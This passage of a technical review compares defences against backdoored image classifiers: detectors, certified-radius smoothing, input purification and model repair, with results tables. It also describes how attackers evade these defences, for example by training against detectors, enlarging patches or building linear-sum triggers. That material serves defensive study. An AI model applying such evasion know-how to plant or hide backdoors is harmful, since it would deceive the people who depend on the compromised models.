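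Detection is harder still on vision transformers, now the usual image-reading part of models that handle both pictures and text. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested TeCo and SCALE-UP on three attacks against vision transformers. TeCo caught 55% to 99% of triggered images but also flagged 40% to 62% of clean ones. SCALE-UP caught 85% to 92% of triggered images and flagged 31% to 65% of clean ones.

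The detectors that do better in these comparisons examine the model's internal activity instead of disturbing the input. DetectViT examines the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each area of the picture gets. On clean images, different heads focus on different areas. A patch trigger makes nearly all of them focus on the patch, and a faint overlay affects them unevenly. Against the same three attacks, DetectViT caught 91% to 100% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 0.2% to 6% of clean ones. TED++ follows an image through the layers of the network and checks whether it strays from the path that clean images of its class take. Its area was at least 0.91 for both class-specific attacks on both datasets, with five clean images per class for comparison. But both methods need access to the model's internal activity, so a customer who can only send in pictures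 and read the labels can't use them.

### Refusals, false alarms and attackers who adapt

Hou and colleagues state that their method cannot recover the true class of the images it filters out, and voting can't easily recover it either. If a detector rejects an image because the model gives nearly all its noisy copies the same label, a vote among those copies returns that label, which for a triggered image is the attacker's. The user would need a stronger or different disturbance to recover the true label.

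False alarms can also outnumber correct ones because attacks are rare. In Huang and colleagues' tests, 5% of the images contained a trigger. At the rates they measured for SCALE-UP against one of the attacks, 1,000 images would produce about 44 correct alarms and 291 false ones. Even with STRIP's false rejection rate of 1%, the user would refuse about 100 ordinary inputs for each attack if only one input in 10,000 carried a trigger.

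Attackers can also train against a detector. Gao and colleagues tested this on their own method by adding blends of triggered images, with random labels, to the training data. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and the scores of clean and triggered images became similar. But clean images now scored above 3 bits, close to the maximum for ten labels and far above the usual value of about 1, so a user would notice the problem when setting the threshold. They tried only this version, and an attacker could assign the labels less randomly to aim for ordinary-looking scores.

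Guo and colleagues trained a backdoor that gives the true label whenever someone brightens a triggered image. This reduced their detector's area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-10 to 0.467, slightly worse than chance. However, random noise with a magnitude below 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, greatly reduced the new backdoor's success rate but had little effect on the ordinary version. The ordinary trigger's resistance to noise is evidence against relying on a vote alone. The new trigger's fragility suggests that noise could be useful alongside a detector, because an attacker who makes a trigger less stable to avoid detection may also make it easier for noise to destroy.

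## The case for a proven bound on what noise can stop

The evidence for voting and for detection comes from triggers that researchers chose to test, and an attacker can read the results before designing a new trigger. A proof can cover every trigger below a stated size, including those nobody has tried. On this view, a user should trust a majority vote over noisy copies only against triggers below that size.

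### The certified radius

Size here means the straight-line length of the change to the input, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If black is 0 and white is 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, and turning five of them white is a change of length √5, or about 2.24.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, when the noise is Gaussian, no change shorter than the certified radius R can alter the winner of the vote:

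R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the noise level, p_A is the leading label's share of the vote at the image, and p_B is the runner-up's share. Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to z, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The radius grows with the noise level and with the leading label's lead over the runner-up.

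The theorem holds for any model, including one with a backdoor. The user only has to estimate the shares. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower limit that its share almost certainly exceeds. They used that limit as p_A and 1 − p_A as p_B, and issued no certificate if p_A was one half or less. This procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius.

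On ImageNet, they certified the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, 1.0 for 37%, 2.0 for 19% and 3.0 for 12%, using the best noise level for each radius. Even when trained on noisy images, these networks lost some accuracy on unaltered ones.

### Why the bound holds

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. Suppose A wins the vote at the original image with share p_A, and an attacker then adds a trigger of length ℓ. The defender knows nothing else about the model, so the proof must cover the worst case, which is the model that gives A the smallest share at the triggered image among all models that give A share p_A at the original.

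Any noisy picture could have come from either the original image or the one with the trigger, but some are much more likely to have come from the original. The worst model gives label A to exactly those pictures, because they become rare once the trigger is present. With Gaussian noise, how much more likely a picture is to have come from the original depends only on how far it lies in the direction of the trigger. The worst model therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

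Along that direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For A to have share p_A, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond the original image. The trigger moves the image ℓ closer to the boundary, so A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ℓ/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ℓ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the formula for R gives the same distance.

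Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because some model with the same shares has a different majority vote just beyond that radius. Someone who makes adversarial examples has to work with an existing network, which is unlikely to be this worst case. An attacker who trains the model has much more control over how close it comes to the worst case.

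### Five white pixels

With a noise level of 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 for the true label and 0.1 for the runner-up, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A trigger of one white pixel on a black background already exceeds this radius. Under the worst-case formula, five white pixels could reduce the true label's share from 0.9 to below 0.001.

To cover the five pixels, a defender could raise the noise level to about 1.74, but the typical change to each pixel would then exceed the range from black to white. At a noise level of 0.5, the winning share would have to be above 0.999996, and the defender would need about 1.8 million copies, all with the same label, to establish that with 99.9% confidence. A unanimous vote among 23 copies, roughly the number that the wrapper's timings suggest, certifies a radius of only 0.32.

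Uniform noise, which the wrapper also uses, can be worse still. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proved that no certificate is possible when the noisy versions of the original and the altered input cannot overlap. If the noise changes each pixel by at most 0.3, a black pixel falls between −0.3 and 0.3 and a white one between 0.7 and 1.3, so a model could always tell them apart.

This is consistent with the 2020 experiments, in which Sarkar and colleagues restored nine in ten digits that carried triggers of up to five pixels. The vote can succeed well beyond the certified radius when the model is not the worst case the bound allows for, but experiments can show this only for the particular models and triggers tested.

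Majority voting over noisy copies, or smoothing, would fail against some simple backdoors. Suppose the model adds up the values of five corner pixels, which are black in ordinary digits, and returns the target class if the total is above 2.5. The total is 0 without the trigger and 5 with it. Noise of 0.5 per pixel gives the total a standard deviation of about 1.1, so 98.7% of triggered copies still go to the target class. Even at a noise level of 2, the target class would get about 71% of the votes. Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that smoothing leaves all the labels of a two-label classifier unchanged if the classifier is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Ordinary training on poisoned images may not produce such a simple sum, but an attacker who controls the weights could aim for one.

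The length of a change is also a poor guide to whether people notice it. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of one brightness step out of 255 in every value has a length of about 1.5. Nobody would see this change, but it is longer than the change made by a conspicuous white dot on a black digit. A trigger that slightly warps or tints the whole picture can therefore lie far outside the radius.

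Higher resolution doesn't help much either. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If the width and height both double, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the defender can use twice as much. But a sticker that covers the same part of the scene now has four times as many pixels, so the L2 length of the change it makes to the image doubles too.

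### A certificate for the wrong label

Suppose a user certifies the label "stop" with a radius of 0.64 for a clean photograph. If someone later adds a trigger shorter than 0.64 to the photograph, the vote stays at "stop".

In use, however, the photograph may already contain the yellow note. If the trigger still works under the noise and "speed limit" gets 0.9 of the votes, the same formula certifies "speed limit" with a radius of 0.64. The calculation is correct, because small further changes to the photograph would not alter the label. Triggered inputs are often unusually stable under noise, so the attacker's label may even get a larger radius than a correct one.

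A certificate computed on a suspect image can still be useful to someone who knows a limit on the trigger's length. If that limit is below the certified radius, the clean original lies within that distance of the suspect image, and the vote would have given it the same label. A trigger, if there is one, therefore did not change the label. The label may still be wrong, because the model also makes ordinary mistakes.

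A limit on the trigger's size is hard to state when the trigger is a sticker on a road sign. The same sticker covers more pixels as the car approaches, and how much it changes each pixel depends on the light and on the colour behind it.

### Averaging a score instead of counting votes

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, apply the same idea to a model that outputs a number between −1 and 1 instead of a label. They call the method evaluation-time immunization because it acts only when someone uses the finished model. It replaces the model's score h(x) with h̃(x), the average score over copies of x with Gaussian noise added. They prove two guarantees for this average.

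The robustness guarantee limits how much the averaged score can differ between two inputs x and y:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × (distance between x and y)

The bound assumes nothing about the model except that its scores lie between −1 and 1. The averages around x and y use the same function h and differ only in how much weight they give to each point. If x and y are close together compared with σ, the two bell curves of weights almost coincide. Because the scores are limited to this range, the averages can differ by no more than the total difference in the weights, whatever h an attacker chooses.

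The accuracy guarantee limits how much averaging harms an honest score. If f* is the true score, the average error of h̃ is at most

(average error of h) + 2Lσ√d

where d is the number of input values. This guarantee does need assumptions, though they concern the task and not the model. The true score must be smooth, meaning that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and the inputs must be spread evenly over some region. The smoothness is necessary because averaging blurs everything. If the true score jumps between two nearby inputs, the average cannot follow the jump, even when the model does so perfectly.

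The robustness guarantee is useful only for small changes to the input. The constant e√2 is about 3.84, and two scores between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the inequality is trivial once the distance exceeds about half of σ. An exact calculation of how much the two bell curves overlap gives a tighter bound, which limits the change in score to 0.77 at a distance of σ. For the five white pixels with σ = 0.5, the distance is about 4.5σ and the limit is 1.95, close to the maximum of 2. At such distances the two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap, and the model can treat them as unrelated inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues say they guarantee nothing if the attacker knows σ and can make changes much larger than it without anyone noticing. They expect the defender to catch large changes by other means, but an invisible change to every pixel can also be large relative to σ.

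Raising σ soon makes the accuracy guarantee useless for pictures. With pixel values from 0 to 1, no two pictures are more than √d apart. A true score that covers the whole range from −1 to 1 must therefore have an L of at least 2/√d, which makes the extra error term at least 4σ. At σ = 0.5, the term is at least 2, the largest possible error. At σ = 0.05, it is at least 0.2, but the simple robustness inequality guarantees nothing beyond a length of 0.026.

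These figures are worst cases, and a real model may lose much less accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the user can measure the drop on ordinary test data. The robustness guarantee holds however large the drop is, so the user can safely apply the averaging first and check the accuracy afterwards. The number of copies required doesn't depend on the size of the input. About 1,060 copies are enough to estimate the averaged score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 to get within 0.01.

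### Asking the model about other inputs

Noise voting relies on the model being right about most inputs near the one being classified. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, object that an attacker targeting a particular input can corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs around it. Few ordinary inputs are that close to it, so the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. Their defence instead queries the model on random inputs from the whole range and computes the required answer from the results. The attacker cannot have corrupted many of those results without ruining the model's accuracy.

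They introduce the idea with a program that adds and subtracts modulo n, so results wrap round to 0 after n − 1. The program is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out u. For example, to add 37 and 85 modulo 100 with u = 50, the program computes 87 and 35, then adds them to get 22, which is correct.

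Each attempt uses the program three times, and all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85 cubed). This is worse than using the program once, but the defender can repeat the procedure with a new u each time and take the majority answer. With 101 attempts, the majority is wrong only about 1% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, apart from a small term that depends on n. The vote can correct an input on which the program is always wrong, because each attempt uses the program on different sums. Noisy copies of a triggered stop sign, by contrast, all still contain the sticky note.

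The method depends on a rule that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. Arithmetic has such rules, but nobody has found one for recognising traffic signs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three kinds of task, each with a known distribution of inputs. The user must also check that the model is accurate on average, using a modest random test set. The results require no other assumption about the model and no access to its weights.

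In the broadest of these tasks, each input is a string of yes-or-no values, and all strings are equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parity patterns, each of which depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain values are "yes". Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labels are close to a function, such as a small decision tree, in which every weight is either zero or at least some value τ in size. If the model's average squared error is small compared with τ², every pattern in that function must show up clearly in the model's answers, whatever the attacker did. A standard algorithm finds these patterns, and the defender then re-estimates their weights from fresh labelled examples. The new model has an average squared error of the order of τ², and the attacker's choices have almost no influence on it. The defender rebuilds the model once instead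 of voting on each input.

When the scores are close to a linear function, the defence works on one input at a time. It picks two random points on a straight line through that input, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the two scores to estimate the score at the input. It repeats this and takes the median, which a minority of corrupted estimates cannot move far. The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

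The method requires very accurate scores. In many dimensions, random points tend to lie far from the input and close to each other, so extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ, the model's scores must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For 784 inputs, as in an MNIST image, an answer within 0.1 requires scores accurate to about six millionths. If no attacker controls the noise in the true scores, a refined version of the method reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9. It also prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer for a chosen input up or down.

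Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials, in which inputs can multiply one another. For a polynomial of degree k in n inputs, the error may grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)^k. For a quadratic in 784 inputs, that is nearly ten million, ignoring constant factors. They call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models. For image classifiers, the work is currently more useful as a criticism of noise voting than as a replacement for it.

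### Adding noise to the training data

If attackers can tamper with the training data but the user does the training, the user can also add noise to that data. The user makes many noisy versions of the training set, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. This method doesn't help the wrapper's intended user, but noise in the training images can stop the models from learning the trigger.

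In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) treated training and prediction as a single function whose input is all the training images, their labels and the image to classify. A smoothing theorem can therefore cover changes to any of these. They used 100 black-and-white training images of the digits 1 and 7, and kept each pixel and label with probability 0.9, flipping it otherwise. They then trained 10,000 small networks on the noisy data. They could guarantee the correct label for 36% of 1,000 test images if the attacker changed at most two pixels or labels in total.

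Two changes are too few for even the smallest ordinary backdoor, which needs three: one pixel in a training image, that image's label, and one pixel in the test image. The 36% is also low for a choice between two digits. A program that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, and no attacker could alter its answers. Wang and colleagues concluded that the approach was possible in theory but had limited effectiveness.

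Weber and colleagues obtained more useful certificates with their method, RAB, by measuring the length of the trigger instead of counting changed pixels. They add Gaussian noise to the training images. If the attacker has put the same trigger in r of them, the vote is safe against triggers shorter than

(σ/(2√r))(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where the shares now come from votes among the trained models. This is the earlier radius divided by √r, because every poisoned image adds to the total change in the training set. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64 for one poisoned image and 0.064 for a hundred. The user has to assume a limit on r as well as on the length of the trigger.

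RAB's networks had trained only on noisy images, so they did badly on clean test images. Adding fresh random noise to each test image would have weakened the proof. Weber and colleagues instead had each network add its own fixed noise pattern, computed from a digital fingerprint of the model file, so that the pattern counts as part of the network. On ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

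The tests of RAB used three triggers, each with a length of 0.1: one pixel, four pixels and a faint pattern over the whole image. The table covers only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary network. Certified accuracy is the share of these that the vote labelled correctly with a large enough radius.

| Dataset | Networks trained | Restored accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 40–41% | 23–24% |
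| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 43% | 24–25% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 30–39% | 9–16% |

A length of 0.1 is very short: it allows one pixel to change by a tenth of the range from black to white, or four pixels by a twentieth each. On ImageNette, the certified figure for the faint pattern was about what a model would get by always guessing the same one of the ten classes. When no proof was required, RAB compared reasonably well with methods that search the training data for suspicious images and remove them. The best of these methods restored 57% to 64% of the labels on MNIST, well ahead of RAB, but only 28% to 31% on CIFAR-10.

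Training hundreds of networks takes a lot of computation, even though Weber and colleagues started from pretrained networks and used only a small part of each dataset. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by looking up the most similar training examples, they found a way to calculate the vote shares exactly without training anything. This method certified 33% to 42% of triggered examples in a dataset of spam emails, but less than 2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

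RAB's certificate compares two votes on the same test image, which contains the trigger. One vote is by models trained on the poisoned images, and the other is by models trained on the same images without the trigger. If the certificate holds, putting the trigger in the training data did not change the result. This avoids certifying the attacker's target class on a triggered image, because the second set of models never learned the trigger. However, both training sets keep the attacker's false labels, so RAB offers no guarantee against their effect, for example when someone has relabelled many stop signs as speed-limit signs.

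In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) handle large numbers of poisoned images by training each model on a small random sample of the data. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training images contain the trigger. RAB uses all of them and must divide its radius by √200, or about 14. A random sample of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, so hiding them takes much less noise.

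The framework can add noise to the sampled images, their labels and the test image. The user sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker can replace, how far each training image and the test image can change, and whether labels can change. An f-divergence, which is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, compares the random samples that clean data would produce with those that poisoned data would produce. If this difference is too small to close the gap between the leading label and the runner-up, the attack cannot change the result. Divergences from separate sources of randomness combine by fixed rules, so a user can change the kind of noise or the limits on the attacker without a new proof.

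Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each on CIFAR-10. In one test on the digits 1 and 7, the attacker left the labels correct but could change each poisoned image, and the test image, by a length of up to 1. With 2% of the training data poisoned, they certified the correct label for over 45% of test images, whereas RAB could certify none when more than 0.5% was poisoned. Always answering "1" would still do slightly better. A change of length 1 can turn only one pixel from black to white, so the guarantee does not cover the five-pixel trigger.

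The added noise is most useful when the attacker's changes are small. In tests on MNIST without a trigger in the test image, noise greatly improved the certificates when the attacker could change each poisoned image by a length of 1. At a length of 2, adding noise was hardly better than random sampling alone, which allows for any change to a poisoned image. Noise in the labels helped only on tasks with two classes, because a model can recover from a few wrong pixels much more easily than from a wrong label.

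Rose and Oprea also analyse a scheme by Saxena and colleagues, from May 2026, that needs less computation. It sorts the training examples into separate groups by a fixed rule, trains one model on each group, and adds noise only to the test image. Each example belongs to one group, so the models together train on no more data than a single model would. If the rule depends on the content of the example, replacing five examples can affect at most ten groups, five that lose an example and five that gain one. With 100 groups, at least 90 models are therefore unaffected. The length of the trigger in the test image must still be limited, because only the noise hides it.

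## The case for cleaning the input or repairing the model

A majority vote leaves the trigger in the picture and the backdoor in the model. Many researchers would rather remove the trigger by cleaning each picture (input purification) or remove the backdoor by changing the model's weights (model repair). Unlike a detector, either method can return the true label of a triggered image, and either can work on triggers far too large for a noise certificate to cover. However, the evidence for both is experimental, and each has failed to stop some attacks in recent tests.

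### Cutting out the sticker

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, designed a system that cleans every picture and always returns a label. It begins by finding the part of the picture that had most influence on the model's answer. A late layer of an image classifier produces a set of small maps, each showing where in the picture some feature occurs. Call the i-th map a_i, and let w_i be the average rate at which the predicted label's score rises as the values in that map rise. An existing tool called GradCAM combines them into a heat map:

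heat = max(0, Σ w_i a_i)

Februus uses a heatmap to find the region that most influences the model's label, which on a triggered stop sign is the sticker, and covers it with a grey box. A second network then repaints the covered area, and the original model classifies the result. Doan and colleagues trained the repainting network on clean pictures with grey boxes in random places, while two other networks judged whether the whole picture and the repainted patch looked real. This training needs no labels. The repainting is necessary because leaving the box in place reduced accuracy by as much as 10%.

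The defender must decide how large a region to cover. Doan and colleagues chose the largest region that lowered accuracy on held-out test images by less than two percentage points. Making this choice requires only ordinary data.

In the 2019 tests on four datasets, every trigger worked 100% of the time before cleaning and at most 0.25% of the time afterwards. On CIFAR-10, where the trigger was a flower covering about 6% of the picture, the model classified 90.1% of the cleaned images correctly. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Oddly, the model classified cleaned traffic signs more accurately if they had carried a trigger (96.6% on the German signs) than if they had not (95.1%). Presumably the box covers the sticker on a triggered sign, but on an ordinary sign it covers whatever part the model was relying on.

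Februus requires the trigger to be in one place. Doan and colleagues limited their main claims to objects that someone could put in a scene, such as a sticker, a tattoo or a flag on a T-shirt. If the trigger is a faint overlay or a slight warping of the whole picture, there is no region to cut out. Triggers that work only on chosen classes were also harder to remove. One such trigger in a face-recognition model still succeeded 15% of the time after cleaning, perhaps because the label then depends on both the face and the trigger, and the heat map highlights both. Februus also needs access to the model's internals to compute the heat map.

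### Noise followed by a denoiser

Like the wrapper, later purifiers add noise to the image, but they then remove it with a diffusion model before passing the image to the classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. May, Tatro and colleagues (2023), in *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks*, added the strongest noise to the pixels that mattered most to the classifier's answer. Finding those pixels without access to the classifier's internals takes many queries, about 2,000 per image in one later reproduction.

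Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, avoided those queries by locating the trigger from the picture alone:

1. Add weak noise to the whole image and let the diffusion model remove it.
2. Compare the result with the original, pixel by pixel.
3. Add stronger noise where the two differ most, and remove that noise too.
4. Classify the cleaned image once with the unchanged model.

An initial experiment measured how much noise ten different triggers could survive. Weak noise broke the triggers that were hard to see, and only conspicuous ones survived. The first step therefore deals with faint triggers. The comparison is meant to find conspicuous ones, because a diffusion model trained only on clean pictures should redraw the background faithfully but the trigger badly.

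A vote and a denoiser use noise quite differently. In a vote, the classifier has to read the noisy pictures itself, and counting the labels averages out some of its mistakes. With a denoiser, the classifier reads one picture without noise and gives one answer. The defender can then use more noise than the classifier could tolerate, provided that the denoiser can rebuild the picture. But the answer now also depends on the denoiser, which may blur a detail that mattered or rebuild the trigger. (The two can be combined by denoising each copy before the vote.)

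Yang and colleagues tested their defence without the denoiser by classifying a single noisy copy of each CIFAR-10 image. A patch trigger succeeded only 3.9% of the time, but accuracy on clean images fell to 56% and restored accuracy was 50%. With the denoiser, the attack succeeded 2.1% of the time, and both accuracies were about 90%. A vote among many noisy copies might have recovered part of the loss, since most of the misclassified images were not given the attacker's label, but it could not have helped with images that the noise made unreadable in nearly every copy.

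Across all ten attacks, SampDetox restored between 65% and 90% of the labels and kept every attack's success rate at or below about 11%. It also worked when the attacker had added noise, the same disturbance that a vote uses, during training to make a patch more robust. One such patch succeeded 97% of the time without a defence and 2% of the time with SampDetox.

None of this amounts to a guarantee. Yang and colleagues proved that a clean image and its triggered version become harder to tell apart as the noise grows, and the certified radius rests on the same fact. But the noise they recommend is weak by that standard. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 inside the diffusion model, as they usually do, the recommended settings correspond to noise levels of about 0.02 for the whole image and at most 0.10 for the suspicious parts, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. That is far too weak to hide five white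 pixels on a black background, so the method depends on the trigger being fragile or on the denoiser failing to redraw it.

Cleaning can fail when the trigger looks like an ordinary part of a photograph. Yang and colleagues tried an attack whose trigger combines two natural images, and it still succeeded 37% of the time after cleaning. The denoiser must also be trained on the kind of picture it is cleaning. When they used a diffusion model trained on general photographs to clean pictures of faces, accuracy on faces without a trigger fell from 94% to 55%. Some further training on faces raised it to 89%, but a user without much expertise may not know this is needed.

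### A patch four times as large

Yang and colleagues tested SampDetox on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. When Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, tried a 6 by 6 patch on the same dataset, the trigger still worked on 98.8% of the images SampDetox had cleaned. ZIP, a purifier that blurs the picture before a diffusion model restores it, did no better. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models redrew the patch. If so, SampDetox would have found little difference there when it compared the input with the restored image, and would have applied its stronger noise elsewhere.

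Instead of adding noise, Lite-BD shrinks the image and uses a separate network to enlarge it again with plausible detail. It does this because, in a preliminary test of ten ways to disturb and then restore a picture, shrinking and enlarging it stopped more attacks on average than adding and removing noise. If the classifier's label changes, Lite-BD keeps the new label, on the assumption that a trigger has been removed. If the label stays the same, Lite-BD filters out one band of fine or coarse detail at a time and checks again whether the label changes.

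The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for five of the ten attacks and the average over all ten. Each entry lists clean accuracy, restored accuracy and attack success rate. Without a defence, the average clean accuracy was 93% and nearly every attack succeeded.

| Attack | SampDetox | Lite-BD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (6 × 6 patch) | 76% / 3% / 99% | 87% / 91% / 2% |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 77% / 65% / 6% | 89% / 84% / 2% |
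| WaNet (slight warping) | 79% / 74% / 5% | 89% / 88% / 5% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 78% / 31% / 31% | 89% / 43% / 36% |
| LF (smooth pattern) | 78% / 51% / 40% | 88% / 89% / 2% |
| Average of ten attacks | 78% / 50% / 29% | 88% / 82% / 7% |

SampDetox has a clean accuracy of about 78% here, compared with roughly 90% in most of its designers' own tests, so the two groups probably ran it differently. The larger patch still exposes a weakness, since an attacker can choose a 6-by-6 patch as easily as a 3-by-3 one.

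Lite-BD also has weaknesses. On German traffic signs the plain patch still succeeded 54% of the time, more than twice as often as against SampDetox. On pictures of clothing, average clean accuracy fell from 94% to 73%. The rule about changed labels may be partly responsible. When shrinking changed the label of an ordinary image, the original label was usually right, but Lite-BD rejects it. Lite-BD's main advantage is speed. It took about 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 6.2 seconds for SampDetox on the same equipment, although Yang and colleagues measured 0.5 seconds for SampDetox and 0.07 with a faster form of denoising.

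### Pruning, unlearning and retraining on noise

Purification has to work on every input for as long as the model is in use. Someone with access to the weights can instead try to remove the backdoor once, after which each query needs only one run of the model on the unaltered image.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018. A defender without the trigger cannot look directly for the neurons that respond to it, but can look for neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. Fine-pruning runs clean images through the model, removes the neurons that respond least, and then briefly trains the remaining network on clean images to recover lost accuracy.

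The same three researchers later helped write *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which reports that the idea failed in several backdoored networks because clean and triggered images activated the same neurons. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy on clean images so much that further training could not restore it.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, try to reconstruct the trigger instead. They write a triggered image as

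x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

where Δ is a pattern and the mask m sets how strongly it replaces each pixel of the image x. The repair then goes as follows:

1. Pick a label and search for the smallest mask and pattern that send images of every other class to it.
2. Repeat the search for every label in the model.
3. Compare the sizes. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, treat it as the target class and its pattern as the trigger.
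4. Add that pattern to clean images, keep their true labels, and train the model on them so that it unlearns the response.

For the stop-sign network, a patch the size of the sticky note would make the network classify every sign as "speed limit", while making it classify every sign as "warning" would require changing much of the image. The comparison works only if the real trigger is small and affects most classes. Veldanda and colleagues ran the method on eight backdoored networks, and it identified the right target class in two. For a network whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, the reconstructed patterns looked nothing like sunglasses. Still, when given the target class, the method sometimes found a small piece of the trigger, and unlearning that piece made the attack succeed less often.

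In its first stage, NNoculation adds random noise to images in the hope that some of it will resemble part of the trigger. The defender takes clean images with known labels, replaces between 10% and 60% of the pixels in each with random values, and retrains the model on the noisy and original images together. The noisy images keep their true labels, so the model has to learn to ignore strange pixels and use the rest of the picture. The defender also changes the weights more than usual at each training step, to push the model away from what the attacker taught it. Among the settings that lower accuracy on the clean images by at most three percentage points, the defender picks those with the largest weight changes, and from these the one with the most noise.

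NNoculation and the wrapper both add random noise to make a model depend less on a trigger. The wrapper adds it to every query, whereas NNoculation adds it during one round of training, after which the user gives the model images without added noise. The repaired model should also classify noisy images more accurately, so combining the repair with a vote might work better than a vote alone.

The first stage reduced attack success rates from above 90% to between 0% and 36% on networks for digits, small photographs, traffic signs and faces, and lowered accuracy by about two to four points. On the much larger ImageNet, the attack still worked 43% of the time. Veldanda and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which runs the original and repaired models side by side and collects the inputs on which they disagree. After 200 such inputs, another network learns from them how to add the trigger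 to clean images, and the defender retrains both models on these images. Attack success then fell below 4%, but this stage can't begin until some attacks have reached the system.

### What repair achieves on newer attacks

Standard benchmarks now give repair methods a small set of clean images and test them against many attacks. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues set this at 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. They found that most defences easily remove a plain patch backdoor, but Blend, an old and simple attack, resists most of them on all four of their datasets.

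*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) shows the same split in more detail. Each entry below lists clean accuracy, then attack success rate. "Fine-tuning" means further training on clean images and nothing else.

| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 91.3% / 95.0% | 90.0% / 1.5% | 91.3% / 57.1% | 89.1% / 1.3% |
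| Blend (faint overlay) | 93.5% / 99.9% | 92.8% / 96.1% | 93.2% / 99.3% | 93.5% / 99.9% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 91.3% / 89.7% | 93.5% / 17.1% | 91.5% / 1.1% | 91.8% / 7.5% |
| LF (smooth pattern) | 93.2% / 99.3% | 92.4% / 78.4% | 92.9% / 99.0% | 91.6% / 1.4% |
| IAD (differs for each image) | 90.7% / 98.3% | 93.1% / 1.7% | 91.7% / 0.0% | 92.6% / 0.8% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 84.5% / 98.3% | 90.8% / 2.4% | 89.1% / 26.2% | 84.5% / 98.3% |
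| ISSBA (hidden, differs for each image) | 92.9% / 97.9% | 92.1% / 74.8% | 92.5% / 83.5% | 91.0% / 0.6% |
| Average | 91.0% / 96.9% | 92.1% / 38.9% | 91.8% / 52.3% | 90.6% / 30.0% |

The results varied widely between attacks, so a user who doesn't know which attack to expect cannot tell from the average whether a repair will work. Neural Cleanse reduced five of the attacks to below 8% and left two unchanged, probably because no label stood out in its size comparison and so it didn't modify the model. Fine-pruning did much worse than fine-tuning alone on the plain patch and much better on WaNet.

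Accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal a failed repair either. After fine-pruning, the model with the Blend backdoor is as accurate on clean images as it was before, and the trigger works just as well. The user has no images containing the trigger with which to test the repair.

Wu and colleagues suggest why further training on clean images can fail to remove a backdoor. They compared the same attack with 5% and 10% of the training images poisoned. At 5%, the model already classified 99% of the clean repair images correctly, so training on them changed its weights little and the backdoor survived. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and correcting its mistakes changed the weights enough to weaken the backdoor. Poisoning fewer images can therefore make a backdoor harder to remove.

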